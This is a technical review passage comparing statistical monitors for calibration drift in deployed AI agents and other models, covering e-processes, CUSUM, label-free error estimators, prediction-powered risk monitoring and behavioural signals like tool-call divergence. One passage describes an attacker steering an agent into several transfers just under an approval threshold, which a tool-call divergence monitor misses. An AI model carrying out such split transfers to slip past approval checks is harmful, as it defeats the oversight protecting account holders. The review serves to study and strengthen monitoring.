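An e-process that has run for a long time before drift starts is slow to react. While the agent is calibrated, each case lowers the logarithm of the evidence by about 0.094 on average. After 1,000 such cases, the evidence is close to zero, and once the drift starts, it takes about 670 cases to return to 1.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the logarithm fall below zero:

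S = max(0, previous S + logarithm of the multiplier)

E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM method in 1954 for quality control in factories. In the gambler's terms, somebody tops up the money to 1 unit whenever it falls lower. The top-ups make the bets better than fair, so the lifetime guarantee no longer applies, and a CUSUM monitor that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. The operator controls the average time until that happens by setting an alarm threshold for the evidence. *E-detectors* (2022) proves that with a threshold of A, this average is at least A cases, without assuming a particular distribution for the data.

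Another solution keeps the lifetime guarantee by dividing the starting unit among bets, one for each possible starting case. The bet that starts at case τ gets 1 / (τ(τ + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. Later bets start with less money, so they must grow more to reach the same level. A bet that starts at case 1,001 must grow by a factor of about 20 million to reach 20 on its own.

Suppose an operator makes seven audits a day and accepts one false CUSUM alarm a year on average, so A = 2,555. If the success rate falls from 95% to 80% and the bet is right, detection takes approximately this many cases after the change:

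| Calibrated cases before the change | Single e-process | Divided start dates | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 26 | 56 |
| 100 | 89 | 88 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 120 | 56 |

For an agent that stays in use for years, CUSUM detects drift sooner but is certain to raise some false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives both kinds of guarantee for monitors that combine the evidence from every start date. With equal weights, the chance of a false alarm in the first m cases is at most m/A. With weights that sum to at most 1, the chance of a false alarm is limited over the whole lifetime.

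*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) develops a CUSUM for calibration. It handles cases with different confidences by testing whether the true odds are a fixed multiple of the stated ones. Halving the odds, for example, turns 0.95 into 0.905 and 0.50 into 0.33. A second version tests whether the confidences are too extreme or not extreme enough. To set the alarm limit, the method repeatedly simulates outcomes as if every confidence were right, then chooses the limit so that only a small share of the simulated streams crosses it at each point in time.

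With that share at 0.5%, Franck and colleagues found that calibrated forecasts caused a false alarm every 205 to 234 time points on average. When the true odds were half the stated odds and cases arrived one at a time, the alarm came after 38 cases on average. The simulated confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Detection would take longer for an agent that marks most of its work 0.95, because by the logarithm calculation above, a case marked 0.95 provides only about 30% as much evidence of halved odds as one marked 0.50.

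### Tracking an error rate or a Brier score

The monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas developed asks whether performance has become worse by more than a chosen tolerance. It works as follows:

1. Choose a loss with a fixed range, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a success, or the squared error used in the Brier score.
2. Calculate the average loss on labelled cases from before deployment, and an upper confidence bound on it.
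3. After each new outcome, recalculate a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment, using a method that stays valid under continuous checking.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound plus the tolerance.

The most sensitive lower bound in their tests also comes from betting. For each candidate value m of the true average loss, a gambler's capital after t cases is

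(1 + λ₁(Z₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Z₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(Zₜ − m))

where Z is the loss on a case and λ is the stake. With m = 0.05 and λ ≈ 3.16, an error multiplies the capital by 4 and a success by 0.84, exactly as in the hand-worked example. If the capital gets too large, m is too low to be believable. The lower bound is the smallest m that survives.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee covers mistakes in both the old and new error-rate estimates, allowing half of the total false-alarm probability for each. In one simulation, 1,000 old cases gave an upper bound on the old error rate about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor could raise an alarm only when the lower bound on the new error rate was at least 7.5 points above the old measured rate.

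The researchers tested the monitor, with a tolerance of 10 points, on an image classifier trained on clean pictures of handwritten digits. They blurred the digits, drew zigzag lines over them or shifted them sideways. All three changed the inputs, but only the shift consistently set off the alarm, even though people can easily read shifted digits. In another simulation, the mix of classes changed every 200 cases. Betting-based bounds assume a constant average, so the researchers switched to a bound that allows the average to change, and it consistently detected the gradual decline.

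The main difficulty in using this method to detect calibration drift is choosing the loss. A Brier score can get worse while calibration stays perfect. In the earlier example, where the confidence score was right for every wholesaler's and contractor's invoice, the Brier score rises from 0.08 to 0.128 when contractors' share of the invoices grows from half to 80%. A monitor that allows a 10% relative increase would raise an alarm, and the operator would find nothing to recalibrate.

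A better loss for this purpose would be (1 + confidence − outcome) / 2, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This loss lies between 0 and 1. Its average is 0.5 when mean confidence equals the success rate, and overconfidence raises it. The operator could then test whether the average exceeds a fixed limit just above 0.5, without needing the old cases. Overconfidence in one group would still cancel out underconfidence in another, so each important group would need its own monitor.

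### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which detects any lasting change in calibration and estimates when it happened. It is for models that predict a whole probability distribution, such as one for tomorrow's temperature. It is named after the probability integral transform (PIT), which records where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution. An outcome at the predicted 90th percentile gets a value of 0.90. If the forecasts are calibrated, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Forecasts that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1.

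Each new PIT value goes through four steps:

1. Rank it among all the values so far, and convert the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. Bet on where this number will fall, using a histogram of the earlier ones. With 100 bins, the multiplier is 100 times the share of earlier numbers in the bin where it lands.
3. Update the total evidence: new evidence = multiplier × (old evidence + 1 / (t(t + 1))), where t is the number of cases so far. This short formula runs the bets from all possible start dates at once.
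4. Raise an alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates the date of the change by trying every possible split of the record and picking the one after which the ranks look least evenly spread.

Farran tested it on FriedmanDrift, an artificial stream of numerical data. A neural network learned from 10,000 cases and made predictions on 10,000 separate streams, each with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it. In the abrupt scenario, the change affected the whole stream at once. In the gradual scenario, old and new cases were mixed over a span of 500. In the local scenario, the change began in one region of the inputs and spread in two further stages.

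| Monitor | False alarms | Delay, abrupt | Delay, gradual | Delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

Each delay is the average number of cases across only the streams where the monitor detected the change. HDDM_A detected the local change in 52.5% of the streams and DDM in 22%.

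In all three scenarios, PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of streams and raised a false alarm in the other 3.8%. A stream with an earlier false alarm couldn't count as a detection, so the detection rate adds no information beyond the false-alarm rate. The monitors that did well differ mainly in how long they took to detect the change.

On this benchmark, ADWIN, an older method that compares the averages of earlier and later data in a window of changing length, was faster in every scenario and had fewer false alarms. It has no guarantee for an unlimited stream, and 2,500 stable cases are too few to show how it would perform over several years. Four of the seven standard detectors, including Page-Hinkley (essentially a CUSUM), raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams. Farran left all of them at their default settings, so those results are weak evidence of how a tuned CUSUM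 would perform.

The local scenario is the closest to a single supplier renumbering its catalogue. Its three stages were evenly spaced over 2,500 cases, so the last one began after about 1,670. The average delay was 1,919 cases, so PITMonitor typically raised the alarm only after the change had fully spread. At seven audits a day, 1,919 cases take nine months. Its estimate of when the change began was also off by 1,839 cases on average, because the method picks the strongest stage rather than the first. For the abrupt and gradual changes, the estimate was off by only 1.2 and 6.8 cases.

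PITMonitor needs no reference data from before deployment, but it can detect only changes that happen while it is running. If the catalogue changed before the first audit, the high error rate would look normal. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with an earlier kind of rank-based monitor. When a harmful shift was present from the start, the evidence of a shift never grew. Even when 100 normal cases came first, the monitor detected the shift in only a small fraction of runs. When the drift was slower, the evidence looked much the same whether the drift was harmful or benign.

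Farran acknowledges that the signal fades as new cases enter the ranking and no longer look unusual, and that a long stable period makes the histogram slower to adapt. Farran also notes that an improvement in calibration sets off the alarm, so the operator has to check the PIT values to see whether calibration improved or worsened.

All of Farran's tests used numerical predictions. An agent's run either succeeds or fails, so the transform would need a random number. If the agent gave a run a 0.95 probability of success, a failure could get a random value between 0 and 0.05, and a success one between 0.05 and 1. If the success rate for such runs fell to 80%, the lowest 5% of the range would receive 20% of the values.

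### A monitor for a robot's position

The closest of these tests to an agent acting in an environment is Valentin's, in which a simulated robot estimated its position from noisy distance measurements. It used a particle filter, which represented its estimate as 500 weighted guesses. The robot drifted slightly as it moved, and the filter was overconfident because it didn't account for the drift.

A two-dimensional cloud of guesses has no percentiles, so at each step the monitor picks a random direction and projects the guesses and the true position onto a line in that direction. It then checks whether the true position lies within the middle 90% of the guesses, which happens 90% of the time if the filter is calibrated. The monitor updates the evidence against calibration as in the hand-worked e-process, but with different numbers. If the bet were that the pass rate is 80%, a pass would multiply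 the evidence by 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89 and a miss would multiply it by 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.

Valentin ran the simulation 20 times at each of three strengths of drift, for 500 steps, with an alarm at 20:

| Strength of drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| half the baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
| baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

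The alarms became earlier and more frequent as the drift grew, but 11 of the 20 runs with the strongest drift finished without an alarm. Valentin treats the weakest drift as benign and the absence of alarms there as a sign that false alarms are under control. But the filter was slightly wrong in those runs too, so they didn't test the monitor without drift. Even in such a test, zero alarms in 20 runs would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

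Valentin also applied an e-process to a year of daily temperature forecasts. The evidence passed 20 somewhere between days 100 and 150, after a spell of poor forecasts, and later fell back. An operator who looked only at the end of the year would have missed the crossing. The guarantee applies to the first crossing, so the monitor has to record it, not just the latest value.

### Rolling-window ECE

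Expected calibration error (ECE) is never negative, so random noise in its bins adds up instead of canceling out. This is a problem when operators calculate ECE over, say, the last 100 audited cases and watch for it to rise, an approach many would find more natural.

Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated, and a window of 100 cases has ten cases in each of ten bins, at confidences of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With ten cases, the observed success rate in a bin must be a multiple of 0.1, so in the 0.95 bin it can never match the confidence exactly. Averaged over all ten bins, the gaps produce an ECE of about 0.10 by chance alone. With 1,000 cases it would be about 0.03, and with 10,000 about 0.01.

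In a small window, this noise can also hide real drift. If the agent became 5 points overconfident in every bin, the expected ECE in the 100-case window would rise only from about 0.104 to 0.110. Halving the number of audits would raise it much more, even without drift. An operator comparing a quiet month with a busy one could easily mistake the difference in sample size for a loss of calibration.

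Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets opposite errors within a bin cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds in simulations that the number of bins with the lowest bias grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive limits on the bias and find the number of bins that minimizes those limits. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes the upward bias to using the same cases to estimate success rates and measure the gaps, and proposes using separate data for each. Splitting the data helps when there is plenty of it, but leaves even fewer cases for each step when the window is small.

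A simple remedy is to simulate outcomes many times from the stated confidences in the window, calculate the ECE each time, and check whether the observed ECE falls in the top 5% of the simulated values. This accounts for the bias but not for repeated checks, so an operator who ran the test every day would still get false alarms. The window also excludes older evidence. At seven audits a day, 100 cases cover two weeks, and a slow decline may never stand out within a single window.

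The monitors compare as follows:

| Monitor | False alarms | Delay | Data needed besides audited outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-worked e-process | at most 5% over its lifetime | about 26 cases for a drop from 95% to 80% at the start | one or more assumed success rates |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | at most a chosen probability over its lifetime | longer with a larger tolerance or fewer old cases | labelled cases from before deployment, or a fixed limit |
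| PITMonitor | at most 5% over its lifetime | 77 to 1,919 cases on FriedmanDrift | a stable period before the change |
| Calibration CUSUM | recurring, at a chosen average interval | 14 to 43 time points in simulations | calibrated confidence at the start and an assumed change |
| Rolling-window ECE | no limit under repeated checks | depends on the window | enough cases in every bin |

The delays come from different streams and different sizes of change, so they don't show which monitor is fastest. An operator could compare the monitors fairly by replaying the same old audit records through each one, with artificial errors added from a known date.

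### Tests on agents

No published study appears to have run any of these monitors on a stream of agent runs while the agent's tools, data or tasks changed. The tests used artificial data, image classifiers, a regression model, weather forecasts and a simulated robot. The mathematical guarantees still apply to agents if their assumptions hold, because an e-process needs only a confidence and an outcome. Detection delays from these tests can't be carried over to agents, since they depend on the size and concentration of the change and on how an agent's confidences are distributed.

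*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a closely related method for agents, applies the same betting idea within a single run. A separate model scores the agent's work after every step, and the evidence of failure grows as the scores look more like those of failed runs. When the evidence reaches a limit, the operator can stop the run. In tests on six datasets with three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than using the scores directly.

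With this method, a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. The method starts collecting evidence again with each new run, so it can't add up small signs of drift across hundreds of runs. It also learns what success and failure look like from old labelled runs, and it needs at least 59 successful ones to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% certainty. If a tool changes afterwards, those runs no longer represent the new environment, and the 5% limit may not hold.

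*Recursive Governance* (2026) tests a drift monitor on agents in a simulation. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the researchers had altered and none of the ten they had left alone. The altered agents' drift scores were 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, so these were easy cases. The scores measured changes in the agents' trajectories, so they could miss a fall in an agent's success rate if its trajectories still looked normal.

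*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring after release as change-point detection and lists the tool environment among the things that can drift. It describes the statistical problem for language models in general and doesn't measure how quickly a monitor would detect a changed tool.

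## Monitors for when outcomes are late, few or missing

Comparing confidence with outcomes works only if somebody verifies a steady sample of cases soon after the agent acts. A supplier may not dispute a wrong booking until the end of the quarter, and some errors are never discovered. When outcomes are late or missing, an operator can predict them, use a few verified outcomes to correct many predicted ones, or watch the agent's behaviour for changes.

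### The limit

Refitting without outcomes could not distinguish a case where invoices marked 0.94 succeed 94% of the time from one where a supplier has renumbered its catalogue and they succeed 60% of the time. Everything the operator can observe without outcomes has the same distribution in both cases.

A monitor without outcomes is a rule that turns these observations into an alarm or no alarm. Because the observations have the same distribution, for any number of cases t,

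P(alarm by case t | second world) = P(alarm by case t | first world)

If the operator limits false alarms to 5%, the chance of detecting the drift is also at most 5%. Raising an alarm at random one time in twenty, without looking at the data, would detect the drift at least as often. More cases or a more sophisticated monitor wouldn't help, because the equation holds for every rule. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) states the same limit in words: after drift, no method can certify the old level of risk without an assumption that connects the old cases to the new ones.

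Even a few verified outcomes change this. If the operator checks five random invoices and raises an alarm on finding two or more errors, the chance of an alarm is 66% in the second world and 3% in the first.

Without outcomes, the operator has to assume that the success rate can't fall while the invoices look the same. Assuming covariate shift rules this out because invoices that look the same would then succeed equally often. Assuming label shift also rules it out, because a fall in the success rate would then change what the invoices look like. The simplest label-free estimate of the success rate is the agent's mean confidence, but that is right only if the agent is still calibrated, which is what the operator wants to find out. Amoukou and colleagues note that many other label-free methods rely on correlations that don't always hold, such as a link between errors and disagreement among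 models.

### Predicting errors instead of observing them

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the first model's errors from its inputs. They use the predictions in a sequential test based on the one by Podkopaev and Ramdas:

1. Train the error estimator on cases with known outcomes.
2. On other cases with known outcomes, choose what counts as a high error and how high a predicted error must be to flag a case. Of the settings where at most 20% of flags are false, use the one that catches the most high errors.
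3. After deployment, run the estimator on every case and track the share it flags.
4. Subtract the share of cases that were false flags in the old data, along with an allowance for sampling noise. This gives a lower bound on the current share of high errors.
5. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the old share plus a tolerance.

For an agent, a high error could simply be a failed run. Suppose 60 of 1,000 old invoices were wrong, and the estimator flags 40 of those and 10 correct ones. If it later flags 12% of invoices instead of 5%, and false flags still make up 1% of all invoices, at least 11% of invoices are now wrong, up from 6%. (This ignores sampling noise.)

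Because the estimator misses a third of the errors, the flagged share must pass 7% before this test can raise an alarm. A more sensitive version compares current flagged errors with earlier ones, so it can raise an alarm once the flagged share passes 5%. However, flagged errors can increase even when total errors don't, if the estimator starts catching errors it used to miss.

Amoukou and colleagues prove that the first version's chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, as long as false flags don't become a larger share of all cases after deployment. The second version has the same guarantee, but only for a rise in flagged errors.

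They tested the second version on about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. For each shift, they removed some kinds of case from the first model's training data, then gradually brought them back after deployment. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of the shifts that the same test detected with true outcomes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison isn't quite fair because the monitors had different lists of harmful shifts, with 2,971 for the second version and 1,218 for the simpler monitor.

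The error estimator was apparently trained on data that still contained the kinds of cases that had been removed, so its training data included examples of where the model was weak. An agent's operator may not have such examples. In a harder test, models trained to predict incomes in one US state in 2014 made predictions for other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the change, and only 2% of its alarms were false.

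A more sensitive method can also raise more false alarms, so it may not be better overall. Detectron, an older method, trains a classifier to agree with the original model on old data and disagree with it on new data. In a test on health-survey data with 3,000 new cases, it detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The monitor by Amoukou and colleagues detected 63%, with 2% false alarms.

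### When the error estimator drifts too

The error estimator can also become less accurate after a change, in two ways.

The monitor may flag more cases that are fine. Suppose a new supplier's invoices look difficult but the agent handles them well, and false flags rise from 1% of all invoices to 8%. The flagged share is again 12%, so the monitor estimates an error rate of at least 11% when the true rate is still 6%. Amoukou and colleagues found that false flags became more common in about half of their test shifts, often by less than one percentage point. A tolerance of one or two points would cover most of these increases, but an operator without outcomes can't tell how large the increase is.

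The estimator may instead miss new errors, as it would with the renumbered catalogue. It keeps flagging 5% of invoices while the error rate rises from 6% to 40%. More of the flagged invoices are now wrong, so false flags can only become rarer, and the condition for the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee only limits false alarms, and the monitor never detects this drift.

### A few true outcomes to correct many predicted ones

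With a small random sample of verified outcomes, the operator no longer has to trust the predictions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of data in each period:

estimated error rate = η × predicted error rate on unverified cases + true error rate on verified cases − η × predicted error rate on verified cases

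The predictions can come from a language-model judge or from the monitored model's own confidence. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on them. When η is zero, the estimate uses only the verified cases. The first and last terms cancel on average, leaving the true error rate.

This works even with the judge from the earlier example, which used the same renumbered catalogue as the agent and rejected 6.35% of bookings both before and after the success rate fell from 95% to 80%. With fresh random audits and η = 1, the estimated error rate averages 6.35% + 20% − 6.35% = 20%, which matches the true rate.

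Zhang, Cai and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, however accurate the judge is, as long as the verified cases are a random draw from current traffic and η depends only on earlier data. They use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, and its limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm still holds. The clerks' reviews of low-confidence invoices can't be used as the verified cases, because those invoices aren't a random draw.

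The judge's quality determines how many labels the method saves. By the variance formula in the paper, with 15 unverified cases for each verified one and a true error rate of 20%, the two judges from the earlier examples compare as follows:

| Judge | Best η | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of all errors | 0.73 | 51% of the number needed without a judge |
| Misses nearly all catalogue errors | 0.42 | 93% |

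If η were fixed at 1, the operator would need 6% more labels with the second judge than without it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore adjust η continually using the last 60 periods.

Detection speed can improve less than precision does, because a single period's estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which widens the bound used for continuous checking.

Their main test on a language model had Qwen2-VL-2B answer questions. At step 200, they began adding questions that a larger model had got wrong. The true error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. Each step provided one verified answer and 15 unverified ones. Using only the verified answers, the monitor raised an alarm at about step 530. With a judge, it did so earlier:

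| Judge | Average alarm, η fixed at 1 | Average alarm, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best judge therefore saved about 80 labels, about a third of the 250 that detection otherwise took after the error rate became too high. The middle judge of the five saved about 50. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their tests, so a stricter monitor would take longer.

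In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed the allowed level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor using only verified cases raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm before the test ended.

### When outcomes arrive late

Outcomes that depend on fraud investigations or similar reviews can take hours to months to establish, and backlogs during an incident can change the delay, as Marín and Chaudhary (2026) note in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, which proposes RiskGate, a control system for agents.

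If every outcome is delayed by the same amount, the alarm just comes later. For example, an e-process needs about 26 audited cases to detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 80%. At seven audits a day, with outcomes known after 30 days, detection takes about 34 days.

A delay that depends on the outcome is worse because it biases the data. Suppose suppliers dispute wrong bookings within a week, and the operator counts a booking as correct if nobody has disputed it after 30 days. For the first few weeks, every known outcome is a failure, and a monitor that uses outcomes as they arrive will raise a false alarm. The operator can avoid this by waiting until each booking is 30 days old before counting it, even if a supplier disputes it sooner.

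Late labels also undermine the correction of predicted outcomes. If the latest verified cases are a month old, the correction reflects the judge's errors from a month ago. In the catalogue example, the judge rejected 6.35% of bookings when 5% were wrong, so the correction based on old labels subtracts 1.35 percentage points. After the renumbering, the judge still rejects 6.35%, so the corrected estimate stays at 5% even though the true error rate is 20%. Until labels from after the change arrive, the operator is effectively monitoring without labels.

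When labels arrive in only some periods, Zhang, Cai and colleagues use a lower bound for the periods without labels. This reintroduces an assumption about false flags, similar to the one Amoukou and colleagues make.

### Deciding which runs to stop

An operator with old labelled runs but no new outcomes can also use those runs to decide when the agent should stop. Opoku and Banahene replay them to choose a stopping threshold with conformal risk control.

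They give each step of a run a risk score from 0 to 1. A retrieval step might score high if the documents don't support the answer, and a tool call if it returns an invalid result. They combine the scores as

run risk = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − Sₖ)

With scores of 0.05 for retrieval, 0.10 for the tool call and 0.02 for synthesis (writing the final answer), the run risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.16. If the run risk exceeds the threshold, the agent retries, stops or asks a person.

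To set the threshold, the operator takes the most permissive value for which

(1 + failures accepted among n old runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 old runs and a limit of α = 8%, the threshold may accept at most 79 failed runs. The limit allows 80 accepted failures in 1,000 runs, and the next run is counted as one of them to be safe. If new runs come from the same population as the old ones, the chance that the next run both fails and is accepted is at most 8%. This is a share of all runs, so the error rate among accepted runs can be much higher.

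After a change, new runs no longer come from the same population as old ones, so ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to old runs that resemble the current ones in their requests, retrieved evidence, tool calls and answers. The weight is proportional to exp(−d/h), where d is the distance between two runs and h sets how fast the weight falls. With h = 1, three old runs at distances 0, 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 2.

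The method also reports a drift score, which measures how far the features of current runs are from those of the weighted old runs. The features come from retrieval, tool use and synthesis, so the operator can see which part of the run has changed. A small effective sample or a large drift score is a reason to stop more runs or collect new labels.

The weighting relies on similar runs having similar risk. The renumbered catalogue breaks this assumption, because a run can look identical to an old one but be much more likely to fail.

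Partway through the first simulation, retrieval became less reliable, tools noisier and tasks harder. The table compares ToolChain-CRC with a threshold on the final answer's score alone and with an unweighted threshold on the whole run. Each cell shows the share of runs after the change that failed but were accepted, with the share of runs stopped in brackets where reported. The limit was 0.08 in every test.

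| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, unweighted | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 0.104 (57%) | 0.013 (64%) | 0.006 (68%) |
| Same, average of 20 simulations | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Question answering with retrieval | 0.122 (59%) | 0.010 (55%) | 0.010 (58%) |
| Retrieval with a counting tool | 0.355 (56%) | 0.229 | 0.055 (86%) |

The simulation's stopping rates cover the time both before and after the change. ToolChain-CRC stopped 11 percentage points more runs than the threshold on the final answer did, and let through far fewer failures than the limit allowed. Most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run, and weighting by similarity added little except in the last test. In the question-answering test, the unweighted method let through far fewer failures while stopping slightly fewer runs, so more caution alone can't explain the difference.

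Part of the advantage comes from how Opoku and Banahene define failure. They count a run as failed if any step fails, even when the final answer is right, and a score for the final answer alone can't detect all such failures. An operator who cares only whether the booking is correct might see a smaller advantage.

The limit can mislead because it covers accepted failures as a share of all runs, including those stopped. In the last test, retrieval failed in 91% of runs after the change. ToolChain-CRC met the limit, with accepted failures in 5.5% of all runs. But it accepted only 13.6% of runs and stopped the rest, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed.

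The formal guarantee after a change is also weak. It requires the weighted risk on old runs to be below the limit α by a margin that depends on the effective sample size, which averaged 321 in that test. With 50 candidate thresholds and 95% certainty, for example, the margin is about 0.10. This is larger than α itself, which is 0.08, so no threshold would qualify. In a separate check, the estimated margin for drift and sampling together had a median of 0.675 after the change, which would allow a risk of about 0.75. Opoku and Banahene present it as a warning signal and don't claim exact control.

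All of these tests used simulated data or scripted pipelines without a commercial language model, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how well it would work on deployed agents.

### Behavioural signals

An operator can also monitor the agent's behavior, such as how often it calls each tool or how its confidence scores are distributed. These signals are easy to collect because the agent's logs already contain them.

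RiskGate compares the recent frequency of each tool call with a reference frequency, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over tools of p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the recent share of calls to a tool and q is its reference share. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. RiskGate calculates it for the last 200 tool calls, and separately for the outcomes of the last 300 transactions, such as whether the system allowed or blocked them. To set the alarm thresholds, it simulates 5,000 windows from the reference frequencies and takes a value that only 0.5% of them exceed. The chance of a false alarm from either measure is then at most 1% per check, so false alarms accumulate over repeated checks.

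Such a signal can be wrong in both directions. Suppose an agent normally makes 70% of its calls to a catalogue and 30% to a price feed, and the alarm threshold is 0.085 bits:

| Change | New tool mix | Divergence | Alarm | Mean confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checks prices more often | 50% / 50% | 0.126 bits | yes | 0.94 | 94% |
| A supplier renumbers its catalogue | 70% / 30% | 0 bits | no | 0.94 | 60% |

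The first change sets off an alarm although calibration is perfect. The second raises no alarm although the agent is now 34 points overconfident.

The distribution of confidence is also an unreliable sign of calibration drift. If harder invoices arrive and a well-calibrated agent correctly lowers its confidence, the distribution shifts even though the agent is still well calibrated. A change to the catalogue can also make the agent miscalibrated without shifting the distribution.

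Marín and Chaudhary give an example of an attack that monitoring divergence in tool calls would miss. An attacker gets an agent to make five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each just below the $5,000 level that requires a second approval. The divergence reaches only about 0.002 bits, well below the alert threshold of 0.085. A separate rule that looks for sequences of transfers blocks the fifth one. These results come from a worked calculation, and the paper doesn't evaluate RiskGate empirically.

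*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 signals into an Agent Stability Index for multi-agent systems. The signals include tool choice, the order of tool calls, output length, agreement between agents and how often people intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index is 1 when nothing has changed, and it triggers an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

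Confidence calibration, one of the 12 signals, requires outcomes and has a weight of 0.10. If calibration failed completely and the other 11 signals stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.90 and would not trigger an alarm.

Rath reports that in 847 simulated workflows, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and agents with a low index succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Because the workflows were simulated, these figures aren't evidence of how often deployed agents drift or how well the index tracks their success. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the figure of 73 interactions to support their claim that agents can become unsafe within hundreds of operations.

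### Using weak signals to direct audits

The operator can use a behavioural alarm to decide when to check more cases, although the alarm doesn't show whether calibration has changed. For the agent that books 700 invoices a day without review, the operator audits 5%, or 35 a day. After an alarm, the operator could audit 20% for a day, or 140 invoices, and start a new e-process on them. If the success rate has fallen from 95% to 80%, detecting the drop would take about 26 audits, which the operator could finish in a few hours.

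If nothing is wrong, the 105 extra audits cost 105 at the earlier prices of 1 per review and 10 per error. They also catch about five ordinary errors, which saves about 52, so the net cost is about 53. In the same example, a day of undetected drift wasted 700. Each new e-process adds a false-alarm risk of up to 5%, so an operator who gets many behavioural alarms should require stronger evidence from each test.

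The operator can use label-free error estimates in the same way, auditing the groups of invoices where the estimator has started to flag more cases. When estimating the overall error rate, the operator should still weight the results to account for the audit rates. The ordinary 35 audits a day must also continue, because a renumbered catalogue might not change the agent's behaviour or the estimator's flags.

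## Records from deployed systems

The longest records of calibration drift come from hospitals, where staff usually document what happened to a patient regardless of what a model predicted. Language-model agents have no comparable record. The evidence about them consists of simulations, practitioners' accounts, workshop reports and vendors' advice.

### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models that predict whether a hospital patient will suffer a sudden loss of kidney function. They fitted the models to admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then applied them unchanged to admissions from the next nine years.

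All seven models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. Patients also got older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

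A change in the mix of patients probably can't explain this. Older and sicker patients should have had more kidney injuries, not fewer. By van Amsterdam's rule for models that predict future events, a change in mix should also have disturbed the ranking more than the calibration, but the opposite happened. More likely, patients with the same recorded characteristics had become less likely to suffer an injury, for example because prevention had improved. For an agent, the equivalent would be a tool that improves or degrades without changing the information available to the agent.

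Heart surgery provides a more extreme case. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after an operation, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Average predicted risk | Observed mortality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | +1.5 points |
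| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | +4.8 points |

Somebody who watched only the predictions would have concluded that surgery was becoming more dangerous.

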